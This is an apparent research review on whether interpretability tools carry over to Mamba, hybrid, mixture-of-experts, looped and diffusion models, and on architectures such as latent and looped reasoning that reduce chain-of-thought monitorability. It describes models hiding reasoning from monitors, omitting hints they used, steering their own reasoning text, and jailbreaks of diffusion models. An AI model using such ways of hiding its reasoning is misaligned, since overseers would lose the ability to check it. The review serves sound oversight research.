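The numbers c₀, c₁ and so on differ from token to token, but researchers can compute them from the model's mixing matrices. They must also choose whether a sparse autoencoder reads one stream, the average of the streams, or all four at once. In theory, then, having several streams makes these methods more work to apply but doesn't rule them out.

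### Steering, lenses and probes on recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three methods on Mamba and RWKV and compared the results with those from transformers of similar size.

The first method was steering. The researchers took a model's vectors for answers that showed a behaviour, subtracted its vectors for answers that didn't, and averaged the differences. They then added multiples of this average while the model ran. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility (accepting correction). Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 on a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.20 on BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion parameters trained on the same dataset. At this size, it had little or no effect on refusal and sycophancy. On RWKV, with 7 billion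 parameters, some effects were smaller than on Llama 2, but they were more consistent across layers.

Recurrent models can also be steered through their fixed-size state, which transformers don't have. Paulo and colleagues computed the difference between RWKV's states for "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to the state before the model answered. The model then wrote a story in French about dogs. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the effects weren't additive.

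The second method was the tuned lens, which applies a simple learned correction to each layer's output before reading off a prediction. As in transformers, it predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and it improved steadily with depth. Mamba uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so a lens on its earliest layers mostly returns the input, which a researcher could mistake for a prediction.

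The third test matters most for safety because it measures whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned 11 versions each of Mamba and BTLM to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

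Across six ways of fitting the probe, the average score ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 for Mamba and from 0.66 to 0.75 for the transformer. The summary table gives 0.52 for one of the transformer's probes, but the detailed results average 0.71, so the lower figure looks like a copying error. A related detector, meant to flag hard "Bob" questions as unusual, scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on the transformer (0.81 to 0.85). On two of the arithmetic tasks, the probes scored close to chance for both architectures.

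These results are encouraging, but the models were small, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test tools for finding circuits. Circuit analysis has to explain what a model's parts do, and a new architecture changes those parts, whereas probes and steering mostly treat a layer as a source of vectors.

### Facts and circuits in Mamba

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, came closer to testing this. They used activation patching to find where Mamba recalls facts. For the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", the right answer is "basketball". They replaced Jordan with Pelé, which changes the answer to "soccer", and then copied single vectors from the Jordan run into the Pelé run. The effect of a vector is

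(p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

where each p is the probability of "basketball" in that run. If it is 0.80 with Jordan, 0.05 with Pelé and 0.50 after patching, the effect is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested Mamba on 400 facts and found that two places mattered most for recall: the last token of the person's name in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in later layers. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in GPT models. A technique for editing single facts in transformers also worked on Mamba. The technique normally changes a feed-forward network, but Mamba has no separate ones, so the researchers tried three other matrices in each layer. They got the best results from the one that produces the layer's output.

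Mamba matched transformers only in part. In transformers, feed-forward networks act mainly at the early site and attention at the late one. Mamba's state-space component acted at the late site, as attention does, but no component specialised in the early site. Attention knock-out also carried over only in part. Mamba mixes neighbouring tokens and applies a non-linear function before it updates its state, so the researchers couldn't remove what one particular token had received from another. They could only stop a token from passing information to any later token, which is a much less precise test.

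In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked whether the two architectures learn the same features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a 160-million-parameter transformer, and on a 130-million-parameter Mamba model trained on the same text as Pythia. For each Pythia feature, they searched for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens.

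The average best correlation between the two architectures was 0.74. For comparison, it was 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Most of the mismatch therefore came from the autoencoders, some came from retraining the model, and changing the architecture added only 0.02.

This is the best evidence that findings from one architecture can still be useful in another. Researchers also have to find features again when a lab trains a new transformer. But the closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and the features that matter for safety, such as one for deception, are likely to be complex. Wang and colleagues also caution that autoencoders miss some features and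 that rare ones may differ more between architectures.

Single neurons hardly matched, so a catalogue of a transformer's neurons would be of little use for Mamba. A well-known circuit did have a counterpart. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, models tend to predict B when A appears again. A transformer does this with two attention heads, one that looks at the previous token and one that searches for earlier matches. Mamba merges the two neighbouring tokens and stores the pair in the state of its layer 17, one token late, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. The algorithm carried over, but a search for attention heads would not have found it in Mamba.

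### When a method runs but gives wrong results

A method that runs but returns plausible nonsense is more dangerous than one that fails visibly and wastes some time. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a model's output score among the input words, working backward layer by layer. The shares should add up to the original score, but in Mamba the standard rules break this condition in three places.

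The simplest of the three is a gate, where the model multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If both are proportional to the input x, the output is y = ax². A basic version of the method multiplies the slope, 2ax, by x, which gives 2ax² = 2y, so the gate doubles the relevance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correct this by treating half of the output as a constant, and they derive similar corrections for the activation function and the state update.

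They tested the explanations by removing words in order of supposed importance, which should change the prediction quickly if the ranking is right. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model on short medical biographies, random rankings scored −0.04 and the basic method did worse, at −1.43. A version with rules borrowed from transformers scored 5.31, and the corrected method scored 7.08.

The basic method ran without an error message, so a lab that moved its tools to a new architecture and checked only that they produced output could trust explanations that are worse than having no explanation.

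### Hybrids

Hybrids matter most because they are the main replacement for full attention that labs have put into large models. A hybrid still has some attention heads, but studying only those leaves out the rest of the model.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) shows what this would miss. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one word. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the answer first emerged at layer 19, a full-attention layer, but the three linear-attention layers just before it had prepared the query. When the researchers copied the output of those three layers from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another, the model gave the first word's value in 99% of cases.

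Removing the same three layers cut the share of layer 19's attention that went to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers made up for the loss, so anyone who measured only accuracy would have wrongly judged the three layers unimportant.

One finding carried over surprisingly well between Qwen and Granite, although different companies trained them separately and Granite has Mamba-2 layers where Qwen has Gated DeltaNet. When Zeng and colleagues replaced Granite's query-building layers with Qwen's, without retraining either model, the combined model's accuracy returned to between 0.92 and 0.94. In larger Qwen models, however, several groups of layers share this function, so a finding from a small hybrid may need revision even within one model family.

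Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, tested 12 models, including ordinary transformers and hybrids, on two-step questions. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to get from the ball to Alice before it can answer "garden". They copied the vector at the last token from one story into another. In all 12 models, an attention layer turned the intermediate name into the answer. Attention accounted for 95% of this step in Nvidia's Nemotron-H, although only 4 of the 28 layers that pass information between tokens use attention.

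Some hybrids could also look up a fact after their last attention layer. When Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of the later recurrent layers, the odds of the matching answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Three of the seven hybrids tested showed no effect, and neither architecture nor training explained the difference.

Patching therefore works well on hybrids, but researchers have to check the findings on each model. A monitor that used attention weights to identify the parts of a text that influenced an answer could miss some of those parts. The hybrids in these studies are far smaller than Kimi K3, so its layers may not have the same roles.

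### Experts, loops and diffusion

Labs adopted mixture of experts to save compute, but it may also have made models easier to interpret. A neuron in an ordinary feed-forward network often responds to several unrelated things. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, trained probes for 58 concepts on 12 models and measured how well a single neuron could detect each concept. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly as good as a large group, while in ordinary models a group was usually necessary. This advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token.

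The comparison's design somewhat favours experts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues picked the best layer in an ordinary model but the best single expert in a mixture-of-experts model, where there were many more candidates. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. Their more practical result came from using a language model to label hundreds of whole experts. Many performed a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

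Barez and colleagues explain that mixture-of-experts models make activation patching harder. Changing a vector in one layer may cause routers in later layers to pick different experts, which makes it hard to separate the direct effect of the change from the effect of the new routing. There are also more possible circuits to search. A router that picks 8 of 256 experts, as in DeepSeek V3, can choose among about 410 trillion combinations in each layer.

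Looped models, which apply the same layers several times for each token, give mixed results. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, applied the logit lens, probes and measures of attention to four of them. An ordinary transformer goes through stages, from mixing information between tokens to refining its prediction. In most of the looped models, each pass through the loop repeated these stages, and much of what researchers know about ordinary transformers therefore still helped. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, was the exception. Blayney and colleagues think this is because it normalises its residual stream at every layer.

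*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) had already reported that lens readings from Huginn's layers depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues write that the loop can also help. Every pass ends at the same point in the network, so researchers can read each pass with the model's own output step, while a lens on an ordinary middle layer is only an approximation. But Olszowiec and colleagues also cite a lens that worked within a pass of the looped model Ouro and failed at the boundary between passes.

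Researchers have to measure different things in text diffusion models. Many studies use the next token as a sign of a model's behaviour, such as "yes" or "no" after a harmful request, but a diffusion model fills in many positions at once. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, and found the approach was "not plug-and-play". They had to decide whether to train on hidden or visible positions. To steer the models, they also had to decide which positions to change, then repeat the change at each of 30 revision steps.

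After these adjustments, the autoencoders found features that people could understand, and steering in the deepest layers was clearly more effective than in comparable ordinary models. On a combined measure of the intended change and the text's fluency, Dream scored up to 0.38 at its deepest tested layer, while Qwen 2.5 scored −0.02. Qwen did slightly better in one of the middle layers.

### Software

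Software has been a smaller obstacle than expected. Paulo and colleagues needed only lightly modified copies of code written for transformers. The corrections in *MambaLRP* only require marking certain values as constants in PyTorch, a standard programming library. Sen Sharma and colleagues did some of their early work on a version of Mamba that a colleague had adapted for research.

Fast kernels, such as FlashAttention and the first Mamba kernel, don't write out the values researchers want to study, so researchers need slower versions that do. This hasn't stopped work on transformers, and agents that can write kernels can probably write research versions too. Checking that the new tools give correct results will take longer, as the failure on Mamba suggests.

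### Refusal training and its tests

Labs also train models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding or demonstrating good answers, which requires no particular kind of layer. Alibaba and Moonshot have turned hybrids into chat models, so ordinary instruction training works on them. It is less certain that refusals in hybrids remain as reliable when somebody tries to get around them.

Refusal training may not carry over well to diffusion models. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that refusal training in ordinary models mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. That often works because the model writes the rest of the answer after a refusal has begun. A diffusion model can settle later parts of an answer before the opening, so training that mostly shapes the opening gives less protection. *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Zichen Wen and colleagues, 2025) reported that safety-trained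 diffusion models were vulnerable to requests that exploit the way they fill in text. Developers of these models would have to include partly completed answers in both safety training and testing.

There is too little evidence to say whether refusal training works as well on pure state-space models as on transformers. Steering had an equally weak effect on refusals in Mamba and in the transformer of the same size, and the researchers had trained both on general chat data, so the result doesn't settle the question. A fair test would train a state-space model and a transformer on the same text, give them the same safety training, and then try the same attacks on both. One plausible weakness of state-space models is that their fixed-size state may lose a safety instruction from the start of a very long text. Hybrids should be less likely to have this problem, since some of their layers can still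 read the instruction.

Olszowiec and colleagues tested how looped models behave when random noise disturbs their internal vectors. The noise turned a refusal into a harmful answer in at most 4% of cases. Under strong noise, models that receive the prompt only at the start of the first pass misread requests and refused unreliably, while models that receive it again at every pass were affected much less. Random noise is a weak substitute for a deliberate attack, so the results are better evidence about stability than about security. They do show that two looped designs can need different safety tests.

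### Reusing safety evidence

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. If a lab retrains the same transformer on new data, it can't assume that the new model will refuse the same requests. It can more reasonably assume that its testing methods still work, for instance that a certain kind of probe still catches false answers. If the architecture changes, that assumption is in doubt too.

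The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has rules on reuse. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer can skip some work, including evaluation by independent outsiders, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that already counts as safe. The developer has to establish this separately for each kind of risk, on roughly these conditions:

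1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

The Code therefore names architecture as something to check, but a new architecture alone doesn't rule out reuse. The developer also needs to know enough about the reference model's architecture to compare the two, which is easy if the reference model is its own but hard if it is a rival's closed model.

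The second condition decides the outcome for most new flagships, whatever their architecture, because a lab rarely releases a flagship that is no more capable than the last. The third condition matters most when a lab makes an existing model cheaper to run. DeepSeek's switch to sparse attention in V3.2-Exp is a good example, since the scores hardly changed. The Code leaves it to judgement whether a careful developer would expect such a switch to increase any risk, and there is little evidence either way. Similar scores also aren't very reassuring, given MiniMax's experience with its first hybrid.

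Companies have put less emphasis on architecture in their safety frameworks. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, or every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2025 framework focused on large gains in capability and significant changes in how people can use a model. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since revised their rules.

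Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so under these rules a new architecture counted only to the extent that it improved efficiency. Kimi Linear's small gain in training efficiency would have used little of a fourfold allowance, even though the design replaces three quarters of the attention layers that many interpretability tools were built to analyze.

A better rule would require a lab to retest its safety tools whenever it changes attention, the residual stream or the way the model generates text. The lab could follow the experiment with "Alice" and "Bob" by training a copy of the new model to give wrong answers in known circumstances, then checking whether its probes still find the right answers. This costs far less than pretraining a model, and it can reveal a tool that runs normally but no longer works.

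## Architectures that would hide a model's reasoning

Developers can also learn about a model without interpretability tools, by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that this can work far better than watching only what the model does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford said reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

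People can read a model's reasoning partly because of its architecture. A transformer can only do long reasoning by writing it out, and some alternative architectures would remove that need.

### Why a transformer writes down long reasoning

In a standard transformer, information moves up from layer to layer as the model processes each token. Attention also carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but only within the same layer, so layer 60, for example, reads only the keys and values that layer 60 computed for earlier tokens. A result can get from the last layer back to the first only through the token the model writes, which enters at the first layer in the next pass.

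A model with 100 layers can do about 100 steps in sequence before it has to write a token. The figure is rough, because a layer contains both attention and a feed-forward network, and one step of reasoning may need several layers. Looking back at earlier tokens doesn't raise the limit, since a result from layer 60 of an earlier token can only reach layer 61 or higher of a later one. Wider layers don't raise it either, because they only let a model do more calculations in parallel, and a calculation that needs another's result still has to come after it.

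Suppose a model has to square a number, divide it by a large number whose factors nobody knows, keep the remainder, and repeat this 1,000 times. Nobody has found a shortcut, so each round must wait for the one before. Even if the model could do one round per layer, 100 layers would complete only 100 of the rounds. If it writes down each remainder, it can start again at the first layer and do as many rounds as the task requires. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem.

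People can understand a model's written reasoning because pretraining teaches the model to predict human writing, so it learns to use words roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning then rewards reasoning that leads to good answers, whether or not anyone can follow it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) suggests that pretraining still has more influence on the text, but that this could change if labs scale up reinforcement learning a lot.

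### How much a token can carry

A token can also carry far less information than a vector. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers holds 131,072 bits, as many as about 7,900 tokens. A model that passed on the vector instead of the token could keep details and half-formed alternatives that a single token leaves out.

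Both figures are upper limits. A token conveys 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 tokens are equally likely, and in ordinary text the next token is often easy to guess. If the model gives its chosen token a probability of one half, the choice conveys 1 bit. The numbers in a vector also depend on each other, and much of their precision is noise. Rounding them to 8 bits halves the nominal capacity but usually changes the output very little. The information is also useful only if the model has learned in training to use it in the next pass.

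### Latent reasoning in practice

Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, is the best-known example of latent reasoning. The model feeds the last layer's vector back in as the next input for a set number of steps, then switches back to text and gives its answer.

Hao and colleagues started with problems that came with written solutions. They replaced the first written step with latent steps, trained the model to predict the rest, then replaced the second step too, and so on. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019:

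| Test | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Logic (ProntoQA) | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Logic that requires planning (ProsQA) | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

Coconut also generated far fewer tokens, counting each latent step as one. It needed 14 on the planning test, compared with 49 for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues suggested that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written step commits the model to one. But Coconut did clearly worse at maths, and results from GPT-2 are weak evidence about a frontier model.

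Other designs remove the text only partly. Soft Thinking (2025) feeds the model a weighted mixture of several tokens' vectors instead of a single token. Another team reported later that year that models mostly follow the strongest token in the mixture, so some of the mixture's capacity goes unused. Abstract Chain-of-Thought (2026) adds tokens to the vocabulary that have no meaning in any human language. The full-bandwidth transformer (August 2026) passes a vector from each position to the next alongside the text. This design may be the hardest to monitor, because the model can write normal-looking sentences while much of its reasoning takes place in the vectors.

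Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, instead repeat some of their layers before writing each token. Huginn, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, has eight layers and repeats the middle four. With 32 repeats, each token passes through 132 layers. Huginn solved none of the GSM8K problems with one pass through the loop and between 35% and 42% with 32 passes, depending on how strictly the answer format was graded. ByteDance's Ouro, from later that year, has up to 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times. ByteDance reported that Ouro matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters.

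A looped model still has to output a token after its last repeat, so the number of repeats limits its hidden reasoning. Looping also doesn't always add depth. If a lab replaced a 120-layer model with a 60-layer model that runs twice, the new model would have no more room for hidden reasoning. GLM-5.4's 106 layer applications are close to the range of ordinary transformers. But raising the number of repeats is much easier than building a model with ten times as many layers.

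### Why parallel training favours written reasoning

When a 100-layer transformer trains on a text of 10,000 tokens, all the tokens are already there, so the chips can process every position at once. They work through 100 layers in sequence, however long the text is. If the input at each position included the last layer's vector from the position before, the chips would have to finish all 100 layers for one token before starting the next, for a total of a million layers in sequence.

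Suppose, using invented numbers, that a layer takes 50 microseconds, a training run makes 100,000 updates to the weights, and working backward through the model to calculate an update takes twice as long as running it forward. The sequential design would then need at least 174 days, no matter how many chips the lab bought. The transformer would need at least 25 minutes, so a lab could speed up its training by adding chips until other limits applied.

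Mamba-2 avoids this problem because its state update is simple enough to rearrange into large matrix multiplications. A latent thought passes through every layer of the model, including the non-linear functions, and nobody knows how to rearrange that computation in the same way.

Latent steps also complicate reinforcement learning, which typically raises the probability of choices that led to good results. Coconut computes its vectors directly rather than sampling them, so there is no probability to raise. Researchers can work around this by adding randomness to the vectors, a step that text doesn't need. Latent reasoning also lacks the record of predictable scaling that labs look for before an expensive training run.

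The incentives that keep labs using the transformer therefore help keep reasoning readable as a side effect. They most strongly discourage designs that pass vectors from token to token throughout pretraining. They are weaker if a lab adds latent reasoning after pretraining, as Hao and colleagues did, because the slow training then covers much less data.

The need to process tokens in parallel does little to protect against models that loop through their layers. The repeats take place within each position, so the chips can still process all the tokens of a text together. Repeating 100 layers four times makes 400 layers in sequence, far fewer than the million that a model processing tokens one at a time could need.

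### Measuring opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind turned the idea of "steps before writing" into a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. The measure counts operations rather than layers because designs differ in what a layer contains.

Their method breaks the model down into operations on at most two numbers and counts operations that can run side by side as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because adding in pairs reduces them to four sums, then two, then one. In general, a sum of n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of 9 steps, with 2 for the first hidden layer, 4 for the second and 3 for the output.

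For Gemma 3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths from 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, both at the longest text the model accepts. The depth of the largest is

11,322 + 20·log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. These are upper bounds, because a cleverer arrangement of the same computation might need fewer steps.

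The measure grows very differently in other designs:

| Design | What the opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | Number of layers |
| Classic recurrent network | Number of layers plus length of the text |
| Latent chain of thought | Number of layers times number of latent steps |
| Text diffusion, if people can read the drafts | Depth of one revision pass |
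| Memory stored as vectors | Number of times the model reads and rewrites the memory |

(The table leaves out the logarithms of text length and vector width.)

If Gemma 3 27B did 1,000 latent steps in the manner of Coconut, its depth would be about 11.7 million instead of 11,662.

The depth of a computation is the smallest number of steps in which it can run with unlimited chips. A design that can train quickly on long texts must therefore have low depth between one written token and the next, so the incentive to train quickly also favors low depth. This also suggests that Mamba-2 and similar layers add much less depth than an LSTM. Both kinds carry a state from token to token, but chips can combine the updates of Mamba-2 and similar layers in a tree.

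Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give stricter rules for what counts as readable. The authors, then all at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, count a model's output as readable if three things hold:

1. Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text or code.
2. The model can't output anything there that has no meaning from pretraining, such as raw vectors or newly invented tokens.
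3. Nobody has changed the model to treat the output as another kind of data, for instance as a code for its own vectors.

For a standard transformer, they give the depth as roughly

L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the vectors and S the length of the text. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens comes to 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a readable chain of thought above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. A thousand latent steps would take the 100-layer model to 8.6 million.

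Sheffield and colleagues find it somewhat concerning that Kimi K3's linear-attention layers give it an unusually high depth per layer. DeepSeek V4 also scores high, but they attribute this to a flaw in the measure, which gives full weight to long sequences of tiny calculations.

The result can depend heavily on what counts as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) compared Google's diffusion model DiffusionGemma with the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model. The diffusion model's depth was 1.1 times as high if its intermediate drafts count as readable, and 28.6 times as high if they don't.

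A low score also doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. The Redwood measure deliberately excludes the effects of ordinary training, so it stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into gibberish. But a lab can calculate it from a plan and use it to choose an architecture before training, whereas readability tests require a trained model.

### Warnings before Astra

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (July 2025) warned that models' reasoning might not stay readable. They recommended that frontier developers consider how their decisions, including the choice of architecture, affect this readability. They acknowledged that monitoring the reasoning misses some misbehaviour, so they wanted labs to use it alongside other safety methods. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki was a co-author, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think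 without showing its work*.

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a broader warning, *Loss of Oversight*. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and identified more than twenty ways people could lose the ability to oversee AI systems. They considered the chain of thought the most informative signal monitors currently have.

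They rated each problem for severity and likelihood. A "likely" problem, for example, has a 55–75% chance of becoming as severe as stated before AI fully automates AI research. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they don't cover systems far beyond human ability.

The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace reasoning in text. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that if it does, one of the strongest sources of oversight will disappear. Latent reasoning could replace text because vectors can carry more information than words, and some small models already do well with them. The main argument against this is the cost of training. Neither argument is strong enough to settle the question, and a cheaper training method would weaken the argument against.

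Taylor and colleagues were also concerned about memory. AI agents currently write their notes and their messages to each other in text, so an operator can read them. Future agents might store vectors instead, or keep changing their weights between sessions.

Vector memory could hide long reasoning even if each session looks harmless. Suppose an agent with a depth of 8,600 steps per pass reads its memory, works on a problem for one pass, and saves the result as a vector. After 1,000 rounds, the chain of unreadable computation is 8.6 million steps long, as it would be after 1,000 latent steps in one session. The agent could write a clear chain of thought every time and still leave out what it had stored. Similarly, if a group of agents exchanged vectors, the longest chain of messages would determine the group's depth.

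A lab could create this risk without replacing the transformer, by adding a vector memory to an existing model as a separate component. The incentives that favour parallel pretraining would do little to prevent this. AISI considers interpretability methods a promising fallback, but not yet mature enough to replace the visible reasoning that monitors would lose.

### OpenAI's looped model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the most important test so far of whether labs' reluctance to adopt new architectures keeps models' reasoning readable. Shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, and Kahn reports that OpenAI used it in part of the model.

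Pachocki and several colleagues said the article had caused undue alarm, because OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. Astra could therefore be two or three times as deep as those models.

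The model is clearly harder to monitor. OpenAI's system card, the safety report released with it, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack. OpenAI attributes the decrease to greater general ability and denies that architecture was responsible. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for greater ability alone to explain. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

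Tests without written reasoning offer some evidence. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that Astra can solve half the time without a chain of thought. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. Astra did especially well on tasks that need many sequential steps, such as following a chain of lookups. Extra depth would help most with those tasks, but a better base model that learned to do more in each layer could also explain the result.

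UK AISI returned to the subject on 2 December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model in the test solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. AISI had cautioned in September that its first estimate for Astra, about 30 minutes, might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

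Astra weakens the claim that labs' caution about architecture keeps reasoning readable. The economic barrier held against the most extreme designs, since there is no evidence that Astra passes vectors from token to token as Coconut does. But a leading lab adopted the kind of latent reasoning that is cheapest to train. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and using more of it.

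### When text misleads without any change of design

Written reasoning can also become less useful in an ordinary transformer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only about 25% of the cases where it had used the hint. Labs can also train a model to do in one forward pass what it previously wrote out in several steps, which removes text without adding layers to the model.

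General progress has a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without text when their base models predict text better. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between lower pretraining loss and the ability to reason without text. A lab that lowers its loss with better data would therefore make its models harder to monitor, even without changing the architecture.

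Models are also gaining control over their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still treated their lack of control as a safeguard. By September, Astra followed instructions about the content of its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's November study links this control to reinforcement learning and to training on text written by other models. AISI found that recent models still struggle to maintain it when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words, but it tested only models explicitly told to leave something out.

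The usual reply is that the chain of thought is most informative when a model can't do the task without it. Using a hint takes very little reasoning, so a model can do it silently and write down something else. But a model has to work through a plan with hundreds of dependent steps in writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that used tasks models could do well only by reasoning in writing. When the researchers tried to get the models to hide what they were doing from a monitor while still succeeding, the models struggled.

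I would be wrong to treat this as a guarantee for every long task.

*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model needs to write down only the harmless parts of a plan, much as a revolutionary might still note train times in a notebook that the secret police can read. The reply also covers fewer tasks as models improve. If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of maths without writing anything down, it needs the text only for harder problems.

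Architecture still matters, because fixed depth puts some limit on how much a model can reason without writing it out, however good its training is. For models that reason in text, some of the loss of monitorability may also be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its answer. This helped in all three test models, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons. The method needs a written chain of thought, so it would be of little use for a model that had moved most of its reasoning into vectors.

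### What labs have promised

OpenAI has made the most explicit statements. In its system card for Astra, it says it remains "committed to maintaining monitorability", and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. Neither statement sets a maximum depth or number of repeats, or rules out latent reasoning. OpenAI also admits in the system card that it is uncertain whether its efforts will succeed.

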